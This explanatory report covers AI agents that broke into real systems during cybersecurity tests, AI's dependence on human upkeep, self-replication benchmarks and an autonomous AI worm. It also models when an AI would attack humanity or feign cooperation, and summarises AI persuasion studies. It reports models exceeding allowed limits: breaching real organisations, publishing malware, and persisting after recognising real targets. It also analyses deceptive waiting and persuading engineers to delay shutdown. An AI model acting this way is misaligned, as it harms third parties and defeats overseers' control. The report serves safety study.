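OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to find a flag in a fictional company's network, and they were told they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, had left the connection open.

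In the most serious incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually identified the system as real, but this didn't cause it to stop.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. It had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be unacceptable, but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's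 application, but stopped when it realized the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had false information about where they were. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence largely supports it for the third model. Shah and colleagues classify harm caused by missing information as a mistake. False information is a much weaker excuse for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic itself considers how far Mythos 5 went to be poor behaviour, whatever the model believed.

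On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a security test. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some.

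Lagonsin (2026) explains in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. The most serious action was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it three days later and contained it within about an hour.

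### The cases compared

| Case | Objective | Strong skill | Weak skill | Dependence on people | Actual harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Fill customers' share orders | About 1,500 trades a second | Recognising a completed order | Staff installed, ran and repaired it | Over $460 million lost | Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes |
| MCAS, 2018–19 | Keep the aircraft's handling within limits | Fast, repeated control of the tail | Recognising a false sensor reading | Mechanics, pilots and Boeing's engineers | 346 deaths | The two crashes, after which regulators grounded the fleet |
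| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Pass a hacking test | Finding unknown flaws and sharing work | Judging what the scorer checked and who could give permission | OpenAI's servers and computing budget | Stolen credentials, limited data and four private repositories | Many runs ended, Hugging Face cut access, and OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Claude models, disclosed July 2026 | Find a flag in a simulated network | Breaking into weakly protected systems | Telling real targets from simulated ones | Servers and test set-up supplied by companies | Three organisations breached, malicious software run on 15 systems | One model stopped itself, and a software registry removed the malicious package |
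| AISI test, July 2026 | Solve a security challenge | Acting online without human direction | Staying within the exercise | AISI's research systems | None known | AISI's staff contained it |

MCAS was one of the simplest systems in the table, and it did the most harm. It controlled the tail of a passenger aircraft and acted faster than the pilots could work out what was wrong. A system therefore doesn't need general competence to do serious harm. Someone reassured by the first inference could reply that nobody denies faulty machines can kill, and that the inference was about AI acting on its own. The recorded harm from AI agents is indeed much milder. They stole data and credentials, and the victims had to clean up.

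OpenAI's agents were much harder to fix than Knight's router or MCAS, which each repeated one error that engineers could remove once they understood it. OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used in June, but the agents found new ones within a day of restarting. They also shared each discovery, so a single success could help hundreds of them. The damage at Hugging Face was limited partly because the agents had a narrow objective and were mainly looking for clues about a test.

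All the AI incidents in the table came from hacking tests with safeguards off or reduced, and in Anthropic's case there was also a misconfigured connection. An agent that manages someone's calendar isn't told to break into anything, and its developer will normally have left the safeguards on, so there is good reason not to assume that everyday agents behave this way.

The trouble at OpenAI began on 8 May with a spreadsheet task rather than a hacking task. During training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, it tried to get access by attacking the software store. The attempt failed. An impossible task and a model trained to persist were enough to cause the attack, and both can occur in office work.

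People or their institutions eventually stopped most of these systems, and none kept running despite attempts to stop it. The delay varied widely. AISI took an hour after discovering the problem, and Knight took about 45 minutes after the fault began. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but nobody at the company knew about it until late July.

### How selective disclosure affects estimates of frequency

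AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second, but AISI included failed attempts and deliberately allowed internet access, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins among runs in which a model could have got online. Neither rate applies to agents in ordinary use.

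A count of known incidents is also probably too low. For an incident to become public, somebody has to notice it, connect it to an AI system and decide to publish. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins. Hugging Face did notice, but might never have learned whose agents were responsible if OpenAI hadn't found the matching credentials. OpenAI's investigation also found an earlier incident, from May, in which agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

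If companies discover half of all such incidents and publish a third of those, six published incidents would mean that 36 occurred. If companies discover and publish nearly all of them, the total would be about six. Outsiders don't know either fraction, so they can't tell which estimate is closer.

Companies also have a reason not to investigate their own systems, because a developer that reviews 141,006 runs and publishes its findings may appear more dangerous than a competitor that reviews none. METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information. The agreed scope did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

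Selective disclosure, however, probably makes the typical incident look worse than it is, because an agent that ends up on a real website and does nothing there is unlikely to be reported publicly. The cluster of disclosures in July 2026 may also partly reflect a sudden increase in searching for incidents, since OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

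The public has neither a complete list of incidents involving AI agents nor a count of how many times agents have been run. The known cases therefore give only a minimum for the number of times agents have broken into real systems. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can calculate a meaningful accident rate, because an airline can't hide the crash of a passenger jet and they know roughly how many flights take off.

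## How much human upkeep does AI need?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on servers that OpenAI paid for. Those servers used electricity from a grid that other people maintained, and chips that very few factories can make. AI systems depend on all of this support, but losing some kinds would stop them much sooner than losing others. An operator can end a program in seconds, while a halt in chip production might not stop existing AI systems for years.

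An AI system can also do without an operator much more easily than it can do without civilisation. Researchers have already built a prototype of an AI-driven worm that needs no operator, but forecasts of when AI might not need people at all range from within ten years to never.

### Operators and software maintenance

An agent stops when its operator ends the program, or when the company renting out the servers closes an unpaid account. The bill for one copy can be small. Most advanced AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the September 2026 rental price of an H100, a widely used GPU, at $2.75 an hour, or $66 a day. A small model fits on one H100, but the largest models need several.

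People also have to keep the servers and their software working. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time, or about 7 minutes of downtime a day, but engineers had to reset or restart many of the servers that failed. One faulty component put a server out of action for 23 hours. During the testing period, a memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring system prompted anyone to reset the chip.

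The whole of Delta went down eight times. Network faults caused three of the outages, file system errors two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply one. Excluding maintenance, Delta had an outage about every 20 weeks. If outages occur at random at that rate, a system like Delta has roughly an 8 per cent chance of getting through a year without one, and without engineers it might not recover from the first. But an AI agent could do some of the engineers' work, because many restarts take only a typed command. OpenAI's agents had already gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

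Training a new model is more fragile than running a finished one. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. All the chips work on the same calculation, so a fault in one can halt the rest. When copies of a finished model run on separate servers, a fault in one server stops only the copy on it.

### Electricity and cooling

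Electricity would probably fail long before the chips wore out. AI Impacts points out that people run the power stations and that a grid has many parts that break and need replacing, but it doesn't estimate how long a grid would last unattended. That depends partly on the source of power. A gas-fired station needs a continuous supply of gas, and a coal-fired one needs deliveries once its stockpile is gone. A dam needs no fuel, but a storm can bring down the line between the dam and the data centre. Backup generators need diesel. A reasonable guess is that most data centres would lose power within days or weeks, but this is less certain than the estimates for chips, which come from records of real machines.

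Cooling affects how long chips last. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, describes records from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its GPUs sat in stacked cages, with cold air blowing in from below. Even in the best-cooled cage, survival depended on position. After six years, more than 90 per cent of the GPUs nearest the incoming air still worked, but as few as 60 to 70 per cent of those at the top did.

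### Processors and chip factories

AI Impacts puts the lifetime of GPUs at about five to seven years. Experts told CNN that companies also replace the ordinary processors in non-AI data centres every five to seven years (*The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, 2025). Newer evidence suggests that GPUs can physically last longer than that.

BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats a much shorter figure of one to three years of heavy use. Goedecke traced this figure to an anonymous Google employee, who was probably speaking to a firm that pays insiders to answer investors' questions. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. According to the news report *Nvidia* (2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, claims that GPUs now stay in use for eight years or more. Huang has a financial interest in this claim,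 because customers will pay more for a GPU they expect to keep.

*How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) cites an estimate that 9 per cent of GPUs fail each year. Zeoli argues that this commonly quoted figure comes from Meta's training run and counts interruptions, most of which end with a restart rather than a dead chip. He reports that engineers replaced only six GPUs on Delta, an annual rate of 0.36 per cent for the older A100 model and 0.82 per cent for the H100. The H100 rate is based on about two failures in five months, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

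If a constant share f of the working chips fails each year, a share (1 − f)ᵗ still works after t years. After seven years, the lifetime that AI Impacts gives, 98 per cent of chips would still work at the A100 failure rate, 94 per cent at the H100 rate and 52 per cent at the pessimistic rate of 9 per cent. So even that rate implies a gradual decline. But the failure rate probably rises as chips age. All these records also come from places with working cooling and staff on hand, so unattended chips would presumably fail sooner.

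Companies usually retire GPUs because better ones are for sale. Google Cloud stopped offering one model nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's Azure stopped offering another after eight, although Zeoli reports that the chips still worked. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. For this reason, the economist Tim DeStefano estimates a physical life of five to ten years but an economic life of only three to five. If nobody were making new chips, companies would have nothing better to switch to, and the physical life would determine how long they could keep using the chips they had.

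Existing AI systems could therefore keep running for years after the last chip factory closed, if everything else still worked. But they couldn't increase their computing power, and they would permanently lose some of it with each chip that failed. Restarting production would be hard. AI Impacts describes a supply chain in which only a few companies, spread across the world, handle each step, and much of the knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job.

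### Tests of self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to new computers and stay there would no longer depend on its operator. AISI's *RepliBench* divides this into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a working copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy out of human control. In 2025 AISI tested seven models on 20 kinds of task. The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds.

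That standard is lenient, since a 7 per cent chance of success on each attempt is enough to meet it if the attempts are independent. The best model met it on the hardest versions of only 9 of the 20 kinds of task. Every model failed a simulation of banks' identity checks, so AISI expected models to have trouble accessing ordinary financial services without human help.

On 11 of the 20 tests, the best success rate rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by summer 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because it had simplified the tasks and tested them separately. An agent that managed each of the four stages 60 per cent of the time would complete all four only about 13 per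 cent of the time.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) later tested the whole sequence, from breaking into a computer to running a working copy of the model. Models that anyone can download completed it against simple targets, and leading commercial models succeeded much more often.

### A worm that runs on the machines it infects

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that needs no operator after its release. It runs an AI model small enough for a single GPU on the computers it takes over. No AI company can cut it off, because it doesn't use any company's service. Each new copy costs the worm's creator nothing.

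The team, led from the University of Toronto, tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines to which they had added common security flaws. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended, so it could use new information without anyone retraining it.

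Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, puts the worm's success rate for a complete attack at about 37 per cent. It found flaws about 80 per cent of the time, exploited 53 per cent of those it found, and copied itself in 88 per cent of the cases where it gained control. It reached more than 37 per cent of the network because new copies retried machines on which earlier copies had failed. But three independent tries per machine, each with a 37 per cent chance of success, would reach 75 per cent of machines, so some machines were probably much harder than others.

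The experiment is weak evidence about how long such a worm would survive in the real world. The researchers supplied the flaws and ready-made tools for copying the worm. They also chose not to give it any way to hide, which would make it easier for a company's security staff to find.

| Dependence | How long AI could run without it | What the worm changes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and payment | Seconds, or until prepaid credit runs out | No longer needed after release |
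| Software maintenance | Weeks or months | Less important, since other copies survive when one fails |
| Electricity and cooling | Probably days or weeks at most | Still needed, but the victims pay |
| Repair and replacement of processors | Years, with fewer working chips each year | Still needed, but the victims arrange it |
| Chip factories and their suppliers | Years | Still needed |

The worm still depends on people to keep its computers running. It used to have one operator, who knew it was there, but now it runs on many people's computers without their knowledge. If those owners went bankrupt or died, the worm would stop when their computers did. It also depends on going unnoticed, because an owner who finds it can disconnect the machine. But the change is serious for the people trying to stop the worm, because they can no longer do so by shutting down one company's servers.

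### What self-sufficient AI would require

Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra defines it in Planned Obsolescence, would need no people for anything in the table and could keep multiplying indefinitely after every human had died. RAND's Michael Vermeer requires less for human extinction, only that AI be able to keep operating.

Cotra's definition requires AI systems to be able to keep running after their current chips wear out. They would first have to repair the power supply and buildings. They could then run more copies by making their software more efficient, but those gains would eventually run out. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would also have to cope with shortages, pollution from their own industry and rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

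Whether AI meets the definition depends on which machines people have installed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI system could run a power station with robots, but people still do the work. If everyone died, there might be no robots at the station, and the AI might lose power before it could build any.

Cotra considers this an advantage of her definition. She expects companies to automate chip and AI production as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. That seems reasonable for AI companies, which already automate as much of their own research as they can. It is less convincing for mines and electricity grids, whose owners may have less money to gain and much more old equipment to replace.

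### The dispute between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, on when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and in January 2026 she wrote that it might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is about fifty years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

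Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from their views of robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, so better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from adequate, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it.

There is evidence for both. GPT-6.2 Astra's gain over GPT-6 Astra in the simulated robot test came from better AI alone, since the robot's body was the same. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the result, reports a similar change in the company's tests with a real four-legged robot. One Claude model couldn't do the tasks at all in August 2025, and by May 2026 a later one did all but one of them in under ten minutes. But neither test is good evidence about delicate work with real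 hands. The four-legged robot was chasing a ball, and none of the models in the simulation could load a washing machine.

Lee's other main objection is that robots break. A human body can work for decades with food and rest, but a robot that wears out an elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. He gives the example of Starship, whose delivery robots already worked well when he visited the company six years earlier. The robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance costs are part of the reason.

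The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If factories make 10 million robots a year and each lasts ten years, the world can keep 100 million in service. If each lasts a week, the same factories can sustain only about 190,000. Repairs would raise that number, but other robots would have to do them. The robotics company Sunday, whose work Clark also describes, says the remaining gap in reliability comes from unusual cases and from failures that appear only after a robot has done a task many times. Short demonstrations would miss many of these problems.

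Production is easier to forecast once it is growing steadily. Cotra says that companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they make 10,000 this year and double their output every year, the total will pass 10 million in the tenth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth, as long as none break. This is close to Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether that period has started, because Lee doesn't think any existing robot is good enough to be that prototype.

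### Unwritten know-how and other routes

Even robots with perfect hands would need the knowledge to make chips. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. If GPUs last about ten years, most of the AI systems trying to relearn the trade would lose their hardware before they succeeded.

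Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error. Lee doubts the first point because he expects that factories have already automated most of their routine work and keep people for the unusual problems. But demand for AI chips already exceeds what the factories can supply, so their owners have a much stronger reason to automate than Starship did. The second point depends on how long the trials take, since even an AI system that can read a textbook in seconds has to wait for the machines to make each batch of chips.

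Physical work could also be automated without humanoid robots. Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, with a person to load and repair them. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do a lot if people redesigned other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs. Cotra suggests that very advanced AI might skip robots and direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He notes that people have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways but are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch as a bird does.

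### How many people AI needs now

Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production process and count the people, machines and power stations involved. Clara Collier, who led the discussion, said this count would be difficult because the industries behind chips and electricity are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. For example, someone would have to decide whether to include the people who grow the chip engineers' food.

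Cotra also proposes weaker milestones than full self-sufficiency. AI might need only thousands of people, or a few hundred, and they might not need special training if an AI could see through cameras on their heads and instruct them through earpieces. Lee expects AI could direct a willing society in this way a decade or more before it could do without people. But he thinks it would need tens of millions of them, because the remaining jobs are widely scattered. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

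Suppose AI now needs 30 million people. If machines did 99 per cent of the work and the rest could be shared out perfectly, 300,000 people would be enough. To get down to 3,000, machines would have to do 99.99 per cent. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly about ten years ago, and that predicting when they would reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard.

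The lower numbers matter to Cotra because AI systems might be able to coerce a few hundred people, or find that many willing to help. Tens of millions of people in many countries would be much harder to control. But the number of people needed also depends on how much AI they have to sustain. A single copy of a small model, on one server with its own solar panels and batteries, might run for years without help, until a part failed that only the global electronics industry could replace.

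## Does needing people stop an AI from harming them?

If AI needs tens of millions of people to keep it running, an AI system that killed everyone would soon stop working. That gives some AI systems a reason not to kill everyone, but only those that plan far ahead and judge their own position accurately. It gives them little reason to avoid harms that leave enough people working to maintain them. People can't necessarily control an AI by threatening to stop maintaining it, because each person may have good reasons to continue.

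### The argument that killing everyone would be suicide

AI Impacts is responding to a scenario in which a very powerful AI kills everyone on Earth in the same second. The post points out that both sides can lose a conflict. The humans would be dead, but so would the people who run the grid and make the chips, and the AI would fail without them. The argument has five premises:

1. The AI has long-term goals.
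2. It needs people in order to reach them.
3. It knows that it needs them.
4. It correctly judges its chances of managing without them.
5. It can afford to wait until it no longer needs them.

If any premise is false of a particular system, the argument doesn't apply to it. AI Impacts is discussing transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as a whole. A partially capable system is less likely to understand that it depends on people, so the argument is less reassuring in its case.

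### Goals that don't require the AI to survive

The agent's goal is to keep a hospital prescription service running until six in the morning, so a grid failure next week wouldn't affect whether it succeeds. AI Impacts accepts that the argument doesn't cover such systems, but replies that an AI without long-term goals also has less reason to kill everyone, because it has less use for control over the world's resources.

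An AI's dependence on human upkeep is a good reason to doubt that it would deliberately try to conquer people, but it doesn't rule out harm that an agent causes as a shortcut or a side effect. For example, an agent told to win a hacking contest by Friday might disable a power company's network because a rival team's servers depend on it.

Even a long-term goal may not require the AI to survive. Suppose a company tells an AI to make sure nobody ever steals its customers' data again. Destroying every copy of the data would achieve this permanently, and the AI could stop running the next day. An AI that can secure its goal forever with a single act doesn't need people to keep it running afterward, unlike one that has to keep earning money.

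AI Impacts also concedes that some humans choose to destroy others and themselves, so an AI might do the same. It considers this a smaller problem than beings that kill to gain power.

### Systems that misjudge their own dependence

An AI system can't account for a dependence it hasn't recognized. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on the real internet after concluding it was in a simulation. An agent that mistook a real power station for a simulated one could cut off its own electricity without predicting any effect on itself.

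An AI could also know that it needs people but overestimate how well it would manage without them. AI Impacts argues that an AI could be confident of replacing its supply chain only after testing that it could do every step. An AI that killed everyone without such tests would risk its own survival by relying on skills it had never used.

The post treats this as a reason for the AI to hold back. But an AI that hasn't run the tests may also be wrong about what they would show. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days acting on a belief about their scorer that they apparently hadn't tested.

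AI Impacts expects people to notice if an AI did run the tests, because making semiconductors or running a grid is much easier to detect than lying about its aims. The post adds that people might request such a test themselves, for example by asking an AI to design self-replicating space probes, and calls this an obviously dangerous request. A chip manufacturer that asks an AI to automate its factory gives it much of the same practice, but the danger is less obvious because this is an ordinary commercial request.

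The concern is an AI system that can cause a disaster but cannot foresee how the disaster would affect the system itself. Such a system could well be built before one that can operate without people, because it needs fewer abilities.

### Rebuilding from salvaged equipment

A reader of the post complained that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it doesn't consider how the AI might try to solve them. For example, the AI might maintain itself with what people leave behind.

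Suppose everyone dies, but one AI that can plan as well as a first-rate engineer is still running on a single chip, with a solar panel for power and two remote-controlled robots. The panel might last 30 years. When one robot breaks, the other repairs it, and every chip and panel they find in an empty house lets the AI run another copy of itself. The copies would need a long time to learn to make chips, but they could collect millions of used ones, which might keep them running long enough.

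They could also use simpler methods than people do. Today's chip factories use extremely complicated machines because those machines make chips quickly, which keeps down the cost of each chip. An AI with no competitors could use slower machines that are easier to build, such as ones that draw each circuit with a beam of electrons.

A solar panel connected directly to a chip can power it without the grid, so the chip could keep running even if the grid collapsed within days or weeks without human upkeep, long before the AI learned to make anything. Many home solar systems switch themselves off when the grid fails, but a competent electrician could get round that, and so presumably could an AI with good enough robots.

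If an AI killed everyone, its survival would depend on what already existed that day. It would have to be capable enough to sustain itself while running on very little hardware, and it would need robots that could do wiring and repairs. Neither condition holds in 2026. But because the AI could salvage existing equipment, it wouldn't need to be able to run the world's chip industry before it killed everyone, as long as it could keep going until it learned how.

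### When waiting is also dangerous

Even a patient, well-informed AI can't spend ten years building robots if its developers plan to replace it next month. AI companies routinely replace their models, but AI Impacts doesn't discuss this case.

An AI that cares about some outcome in the world, and not about its own survival, would have little reason to resist being replaced by a successor with the same goal. But developers who discover that a model has a harmful goal will try to remove that goal from the next one. Discovery could therefore give the AI more reason to attack before it is replaced. A competing AI with different goals would create the same pressure, because whichever system acted first might prevent the other from acting.

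### Attacking or waiting

A calculation shows how these objections interact. Let p be the chance that an attack on humanity succeeds, s the chance that the AI can then keep running long enough to reach its goal, and W the chance that it reaches its goal if it waits. If the AI must survive to reach its goal, it attacks only if p × s is greater than W. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Case | Chance of reaching the goal by attacking | Chance by waiting | Choice |
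|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term goal, accurate judgement | 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5% | 10% | Wait |
| Goal ends this week, so s drops out | 30% | 10% | Attack |
| Long-term goal, replacement is near | 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5% | 1% | Attack |
| Long-term goal, AI believes s is 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% (as the AI sees it) | 10% | Attack |

In the last case the AI is wrong, and its real chance of reaching the goal by attacking is still 1.5 per cent. Its mistake would not make people any safer, because a successful attack would kill them whether or not the AI outlived them.

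Dependence on people affects only s, so it makes an attack less useful to the AI but no less likely to succeed. If p is 0.3 and W is 10 per cent, the AI will wait as long as it estimates s to be below one third. Salvage, better robots and automated factories would all raise s.

### What the calculation leaves out

The AI could also wait and attack later. Suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of staying in operation for five years, by which time s has risen to 0.6. Its chance of reaching the goal by attacking then is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 12.6 per cent, which is higher than if it attacked today or never attacked. The AI would therefore cooperate for five years, and people could infer very little about its plans from its good behaviour during that time.

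The calculation also assumes that an attack kills everyone. An AI might instead seize control and leave people at their jobs, which Cotra thinks is plausible, so dependence protects people's lives better than their freedom. If such an attack had only a 20 per cent chance of success, but success gave the AI a 90 per cent chance of being kept running, the AI would reach its goal 18 per cent of the time.

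When there are several AI systems, the risk depends mostly on the least careful one. If 20 systems each have a 5 per cent chance of overestimating s badly enough to attack, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Copies of a single model would probably make the same mistakes, so either nearly all of them would attack or nearly none would.

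Finally, a real system might not compare odds. Training might have given it a firm aversion to hurting people, whatever the values of p, s and W. Or it might behave erratically, as the models that Hägele and colleagues tested often did on long tasks, and do damage that no calculation would justify.

### Why people may not withdraw their support

An AI's dependence on human upkeep could also protect people by letting them stop the AI, but only if they can withdraw that upkeep. If they can't, they have the burden of maintaining the AI without gaining any control over it.

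The people who keep an AI running may find it hard to stop, even if most of them want to. Suppose 50 companies supply an AI with computing power, and each earns $1 million a month from it. The AI also creates a risk of disaster that costs each company an expected $5 million a month, and this risk falls in proportion to the number of companies that stop. If all 50 stop, each gives up $1 million a month and avoids $5 million. A company that stops alone still gives up $1 million but avoids only a fiftieth of the $5 million, or $100,000, and it avoids nothing if a competitor takes over its contract. Each company therefore does better by continuing, even though all of them would be better off if they all stopped.

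A government could order all 50 to stop, but governments also compete. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects that states which seriously restrain AI would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In his scenario, society increasingly relies on AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as higher profit or fewer reported crimes. These measures gradually diverge from what people care about, but people still get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

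Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Some AI systems may come to seek influence for its own sake, and their best strategy at first would be to be useful and look harmless. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once, the influence-seeking systems would gain more by seizing control than by behaving well. By then people would depend on the AI systems at least as much as the systems depended on people, and reducing that dependence might be very expensive.

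Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells a similar story in more commercial detail. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies start trading mostly with one another, in mining, construction and manufacturing, until together they can operate without anything from outside. Critch calls this network a "production web". It sells people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that it has harmed anyone.

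In one version, some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them, so they don't. Countries with strict rules have already loosened them or become less important. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

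Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Changing the whole group's mind can be easier than keeping one member away. Similarly, stopping one company in the production web would achieve little, because others would take over its work.

In Critch's story, people have the most power over the companies at the start, when the companies still need them and nobody has much reason to object. By the time the danger is obvious, the companies no longer need human workers. The second reassuring inference therefore holds for years in this story and then fails.

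These are stories, and both assume that competition is stronger than regulation, which isn't always true. Aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, although airlines wanted to fly it. In a comment on Christiano's post, Donald Hobson argues that AI systems that learn by trial and error would cause several public outcries before they found harms that nobody notices, and that people would switch off or modify the systems responsible. Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

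### Buying, forcing or winning help

An AI could also try to keep people's support by paying, threatening or persuading them. AI Impacts argues that enslaving or perfectly persuading everyone with the skills an AI needs would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because people with those skills live all over the world.

An AI can depend on human upkeep without needing active followers, because most of the people who maintain AI already do so as part of their jobs. A power station engineer, for example, usually has no idea which data centres use the electricity. The AI would only have to influence the few people who were considering switching it off, such as a company's executives, a regulator or the staff on call.

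There is good evidence that AI can be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

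| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with control |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The expert human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Among participants who were initially opposed, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

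The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

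In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. Such fading would be a serious weakness in a political campaign, but it would matter much less to an AI that needed to persuade an engineer to delay a shutdown for a few days.

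The participants were also paid volunteers who were giving up at most £1, and they were talking to strangers. An engineer with safety training who knows she is talking to the system she may have to switch off would probably be harder to persuade. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so the study is evidence only of what AI can do when told to.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

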